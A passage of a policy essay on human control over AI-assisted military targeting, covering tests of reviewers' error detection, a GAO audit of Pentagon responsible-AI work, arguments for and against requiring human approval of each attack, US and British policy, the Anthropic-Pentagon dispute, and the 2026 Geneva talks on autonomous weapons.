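The last column is necessary because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. The reviewers' sensitivity to errors falls from about 2.8 at the slowest speed to about 1.2 at the fastest, so they are judging worse as well as approving more readily. A commander could use such results to fill in the NATO group's blanks, for example by allowing no more than six recommendations an hour. The numbers would still be rough, since reviewers who catch 26 of 30 errors could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 70 to 95 percent.

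Another group should review the same files without the software's labels. If it catches more of the errors, the labels make reviewers miss errors. If it catches just as few, the files probably don't contain enough evidence for anyone to judge, and slower reviewing won't help.

The planted errors also have to be rare. People searching simulated baggage for tools missed 7 percent of them when half of the bags contained one, but 30 percent when only one bag in a hundred did (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner 2005). Reviewers who know that an exercise is full of errors will likewise catch more than they would at work. At one error per hundred files, 30 planted errors require 3,000 files. At ten minutes per file, reviewing them takes 500 hours, or 25 hours for each of 20 people. This is a lot of work, but it costs little compared with a targeting system.

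Airports already test screeners in a similar way during normal work. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. An army could do this in wartime only if it ensured that a planted target could never lead to a real strike. No armed force appears to have published results from such a test of its targeting staff.

The NATO group spreads control over a system's whole life, from law and policy through design, testing, training and mission planning to use and debriefing. One test before delivery would not be enough, because engineers retrain the software and commanders move it to new places. The group wants a new assessment when a model or its surroundings change, and when someone connects the system to others, because people may control each part and still lose control of the combination. The group's final report was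 still a draft when Boardman and McNeish wrote. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026) describes a report released on January 14, 2026, which seems to be the final version.

### What US auditors found

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's responsible AI work on October 14, 2026. It surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

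Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six responsible AI tenets, which include real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the 2021 memo setting out the tenets is not a binding instruction. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow it, and some were at an early stage, so an official who doesn't know about monitoring may not have reached that decision yet. Ten projects also can't represent all 300. Still, unless someone monitors a targeting tool in use, nobody will notice when its reliability figure is no longer accurate.

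The Responsible AI Division, which should help these projects, had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan remained incomplete in April. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period.

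Training also depends on knowing whom to train. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) reports that GAO has since asked Congress to consider requiring the department to assign responsibility and set a timeline for this work.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delay can get soldiers killed if the software would have protected them. But Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. His point applies to targeting, because reviewers who fail to catch wrong targets waste missiles as well as kill civilians.

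The Pentagon accepted both of the GAO's new recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs, but had not carried out either by October 22. Neither recommendation requires anyone to test whether the people approving targets can spot a wrong one.

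## Should a human have to approve every attack?

Hardly anyone wants a person to approve every attack. Warships already carry guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically, and most defenders of human judgment accept them. The dispute is mainly about attacks on people, and on vehicles and buildings with people near them. Some officials think requiring approval for these attacks would lose battles, and a few researchers think it could also lead to more civilian deaths. Neither the United States nor Britain requires approval in every case. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva gave themselves two more years to write common rules.

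### The case for letting machines attack

Human approval is slow, which matters most in defence against a mass attack. Suppose 60 drones reach a base within one minute. An operator who needs five seconds to approve each shot can approve 12 in that time. Five operators could cover all 60 drones only if no two of them chose the same one. The attacker can probably buy another 60 drones sooner than the base can train five more operators.

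This argument is already largely accepted, since the Pentagon's directive exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review. It gives less support to autonomous attacks on people, because a man walking towards a base's gate may well be a civilian, which is almost never true of a drone diving at the base.

Jamming can make approval impossible even when there is time for it. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. If every drone attack needs human approval, an enemy with a good jammer can block them all. The commander may then fire artillery instead, and a shell, like a jammed drone, can't be recalled.

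But terminal guidance handles the usual case, in which the link fails after the pilot has chosen a target. The machine has to choose a target itself or turn back only if the link fails before anyone has seen one.

Officials also argue that restraint is pointless if the enemy shows none. "Our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop," one British official told the Financial Times, as quoted by Semafor. This is a good reason to want defences that can keep up with an autonomous attack, but a weaker reason to attack autonomously, since letting one's own drones choose their targets unaided doesn't make the enemy's weapons easier to stop. If each side drops the requirement for human approval because it expects the other to, both lose a safeguard without gaining an advantage.

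The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until a suspect opens fire. It also feels no fear, anger or desire to avenge dead friends. Arkin cites a US military survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians. He also cites the Vincennes, whose crew misinterpreted the evidence to fit the attack they expected, and argues that software need not do this.

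Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each planned attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any that would break them. He has favoured a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they behave better than soldiers, and doesn't claim that current machines do.

Some of these advantages come from having nobody aboard the robot and don't require autonomy. A remotely operated robot can also hold its fire until it is shot at, while its operator decides what to do from a safe place. Software can also make a version of the Vincennes error, because its designers build their expectations into it, as the Patriot's designers did before it shot down the Tornado. The governor can protect a civilian only if the robot's sensors and software recognize that person as a civilian.

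Arkin's argument is still difficult for his opponents to answer because it starts from their own concern for civilians. If a machine did kill half as many civilians as a platoon of frightened 20-year-olds, anyone who insisted on sending the platoon would have to justify the additional deaths.

### The case for keeping the decision human

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment and describes a decision he got wrong as a platoon leader, during a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his Rangers and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

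Ramos concedes that software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He wants a person to make such decisions, using information from a machine. He argues that AI calculates probabilities but does not judge, and that more data won't change that. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from behaviour and social cues. He limits the argument to close combat on the ground and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

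The story gives mixed support to this view. All of Ramos's sources agreed, so he had no conflicting reports to weigh, and software given the same reports might have made the same mistake. The story is better evidence about responsibility, because Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no program could have done.

His claim that AI can never acquire this kind of judgment is hard to prove. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warned that the pace of change is a problem for any rule based on current technology. A ban based on what machines can't do loses its justification once machines can do it. Arguments that would apply even to a very capable machine are more durable.

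In *Army of None*, Scharre describes a mission near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan during which a girl of about five or six walked around his sniper team with a few goats. The soldiers realized that she was reporting their position by radio. The law of war may have permitted them to shoot her, because she was taking part in the fighting, but Scharre says nobody suggested it. A robot that followed the law perfectly might have fired. Engineers could add a rule against shooting children, but only if someone had thought of the case beforehand, and the robot would still have to recognize a child.

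The girl with the goats illustrates a broader argument in *Handle With Care* (2023) that obeying the law of war is not enough to make an autonomous attack right. The law lets soldiers cause some harm to people who have a moral right not to be harmed. According to the paper, there are good reasons for this permission, but they don't apply to robots. One reason might be that a soldier under fire has little time and fears dying. That reason doesn't apply to a machine, though the commander who sent it may still have an urgent military need.

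Many opponents also think that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that the military case for autonomy is stronger than critics usually admit, but he thinks the case against it is strong enough to support a ban. He argues that even enemies at war owe each other a minimum of respect, which requires some relation between the killer and the person killed. In his view, a weapon that selects its own victims breaks that relation because nobody has considered the particular person it kills.

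The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has criticized this kind of argument. He thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealized human rarely found in real wars, where people kill out of hatred, panic and prejudice. He also objects to saying that an autonomous weapon "decides", because he thinks the people who build and use it make the decisions.

*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that critics don't need much faith in human goodness. They can argue that the law of war, though flawed, suits flawed humans better than machines because people wrote it with human abilities and limits in mind. The paper adds that even if machines don't decide as humans do, they change what is left for people to decide.

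If dignity requires someone to consider the target as a person, as Sparrow argues, much of what armies call human approval fails that test too. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a listed target is male has hardly done that. Dignity also counts for less if respecting the enemy gets bystanders killed, and people who weigh these concerns differently may never agree.

A human can also hesitate. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning equipment indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few, and correctly reported a false alarm. But when the crew of the USS Stark held fire, 37 of them died. Hesitation is most useful when acting on a false alarm would be far worse than missing a real attack. That was true of nuclear war and may be true of a drone strike on a house, but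 it is rarely true of a missile ten seconds from a ship.

### Moving oversight away from the single strike

Both cases assume that the person who approves an attack judges it for themselves. People who doubt this want to spend less effort on the final approval and more on everything before and after it. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the engineer Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, suggests replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human certification. People would have to show in tests that a weapon can recognize its targets well enough before anyone uses it.

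Automated systems are easier to certify than autonomous ones. The article distinguishes automated systems, which follow clear rules using unambiguous data, from autonomous systems, which interpret an unstructured world and choose between options under uncertainty. Testers can check every rule of an automated system, but they can test an autonomous one only in a sample of situations, which may not resemble those it meets in war.

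The samples would have to be large. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the civilians it encounters, testers would need about 3,000 realistic encounters without an error. They might have to start again after engineers retrained the software or a commander moved it from open country to a city.

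Besides search limits and caps on targets, a redesigned system could require a whole campaign to stop when errors pass a threshold. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces use AI.

These measures could prevent errors that a reviewer of single strikes would never see, such as the outdated database entry behind the attack on the school in Minab. But certification can't account for a funeral procession that has just turned into the street. An army that gives its reviewers 20 seconds may also rush its tests, since it faces the same pressure for speed. In dangerous places, adding certification to human approval would be safer than replacing approval with it.

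### Where the sides disagree about facts

Much of the dispute depends on how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch and how often an attack can't wait. In an invented example, software proposes 100 attacks. A careful reviewer stops 80 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5 percent of the right ones. For a hurried reviewer, the figures are 20 percent and 2 percent. In some rows of the table, jamming also cuts the link in 40 percent of cases. Those attacks don't happen if a human has to approve them; otherwise the weapon carries them out on its own.

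| Situation | Wrong attacks prevented | Right attacks lost | Right attacks lost per wrong one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 wrong, careful reviewer | 4 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 of 100 wrong, hurried reviewer | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 of 100 wrong, careful reviewer, jamming | 4.4 | 40.9 | 9.3 |
| 50 of 100 wrong, careful reviewer | 40 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| 50 of 100 wrong, careful reviewer, jamming | 44 | 21.5 | 0.5 |

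At a front line where the software is usually right, most of the attacks stopped because jamming blocks human approval would have been correct. A commander would have to think a wrong attack more than nine times as bad as one lost to jamming to keep the approval rule on these grounds alone. In a town where half of the proposed attacks are wrong, the rule is worth keeping even with heavy jamming. People who base their arguments on the trenches in Ukraine and people who base theirs on Gaza may therefore each be right about the place they are describing.

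The table leaves out dignity, responsibility and the legal limits on the civilian deaths a military gain can justify. It also treats a lost attack as permanently lost, though a crew can often try again an hour later.

There is little public evidence on the real numbers. Advocates of targeting software often say it will reduce civilian harm by making attacks more precise. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of early American use of AI targeting in Somalia, found no evidence that the software reduced harm. Civilian harm increased when the US began using it. The software may not have caused the increase, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and the number of strikes rose. Humans also still approved the attacks, with the software as an adviser, so the case isn't evidence about weapons that act alone.

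Supporters of autonomy expect machines to become better than soldiers at telling civilians from fighters, and they expect rivals to exploit any delay. Ramos expects that machines will never be better at this in close combat. Nobody has fought a war in which one side kept the approval rule and an equally equipped enemy did not, so claims about how much the rule disadvantages the side that keeps it are mostly guesses.

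### What the United States allows

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban any category of them. Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", dates from the first version in 2012 and is the subject of a legal article, *A human touch* (Saxon, 2014). The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the circumstances, and a commander can exercise that judgment when deciding to launch.

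The 2023 text also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with what its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or request further instructions from an operator. Developers have to test it against realistic countermeasures. Three officials carry out the senior review, before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive it for an urgent military need. The directive therefore allows a fully autonomous weapon that seeks out and attacks people if senior officials approve it.

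The policy is changing. The April 2026 targeting doctrine already anticipates AI that acts while people monitor it. As of early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published the new directive that the White House ordered in June. Tan thinks the existing definitions need an update rather than an overhaul.

On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. A November 30 memo, obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump a nominee for commander by January 7.

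Sources disagree about how much of this requires action by Congress. Vincent writes that Congress must pass a law to authorize a new combatant command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as with Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and some of the planned budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. The memo says that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has. A Senate committee has drafted its own version of the command.

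The command's stated mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. That affects who approves attacks in practice, though it doesn't settle the question. The Army's October 1 guidance calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year. If the Army buys thousands of such weapons, it will have to either employ thousands of operators or require fewer approvals. A senior special operations officer quoted by Semafor said troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

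### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude and a Pentagon contractor, tried to set a stricter limit than the government's own. It allowed most military uses, but not fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit every lawful use.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. He offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve them. Anthropic's objection is close to Arkin's position and, unlike Sparrow's objection, would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

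Pentagon officials said they had no plans to use AI for weapons without human involvement. They objected to a private company deciding what the military may do with a product it has bought. Their objection has a reasonable democratic basis, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's managers. However, the law that would replace the company's limit has no general requirement for human approval, so "every lawful use" largely leaves it to the Pentagon's own policy whether a human must approve an attack.

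On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. The terms it published bar the military from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends on a policy that the Pentagon is rewriting.

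### British plans to let machines choose

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The Ministry of Defence also says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, as Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports.

In May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary. The Greek news site in.gr reported that he was referring to exceptional cases, and that he said some British missile systems could already find and attack targets with limited human intervention. He denied that this contradicted government policy. He may be right, because a government can decide that in some contexts the appropriate human involvement ends at launch. Semafor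 reported that officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were having similar debates.

Britain has not announced such a change, but it is investing heavily in faster targeting. In January the ministry named 26 companies that will develop decision software for Asgard, an army programme with more than £1 billion in funding. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, expects more civilians to be killed as decisions get quicker. A larger project, the Digital Targeting Web, will link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces, with the first parts due in 2026. The ministry's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) asks industry for help with "making decisions faster".

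Parliament's research office, POST, compares the project with Ukraine's DELTA system, which the Ukrainian government says supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock could have spent about seven minutes on each of 2,000 strikes in a day. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, discusses the friction that automation and shorter decision times can create in such systems.

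Andy Burnham's new government has continued in this direction. In August it agreed with Ukraine to train British military AI on battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that defence minister Luke Pollard later told Parliament that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force, and that weapons which select and attack targets must have human involvement. He did not promise that a person would approve each attack.

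### What states have agreed in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a future instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group's chairman, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, later presented its report to diplomats, according to a UN (2026) transcript.

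The group's definition determines which weapons any rules would cover. The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. That wording excludes software that only recommends targets. It might also exclude a weapon that waits for an operator to click "approve", even if the operator has one second to do it.

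The draft described human control as "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The phrase is ambiguous about when people would exercise that control. During the 2025 talks, the chairman asked whether it meant that people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target, as reported in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. After the group finished, Turkey said that the final report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase, according to a UN transcript.

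Turkey is only one government, but its reading fits the group's earlier work. In a 2023 report, the group recommended that states limit, when necessary, the types of targets a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its use. People set such limits beforehand, and the limits don't require anyone to review each target.

In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch still welcomed the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations and its emphasis on the role of humans. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the draft's elements as a baseline and not to narrow the definition.

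The Red Cross wants to go further. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. This would exclude objects such as bridges and houses, which become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. An autonomous weapon could not attack a gas station such as the one in Zaporizhzhia, even if soldiers were refuelling there. These rules would remove many of the judgments that machines are worst at, without requiring a human to approve every attack on a tank.

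In August the UN and the Red Cross called for urgent rules and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 states in support, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions aren't binding, and a single state can still block agreement in Geneva even when a large majority is in favour.

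Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is enough. Their opposition weakened the final agreement at the convention's review conference in November, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

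The Turkish outlet Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one. Britain, which had considered existing law sufficient, joined the consensus. The experts must now consider whether the law needs to develop.
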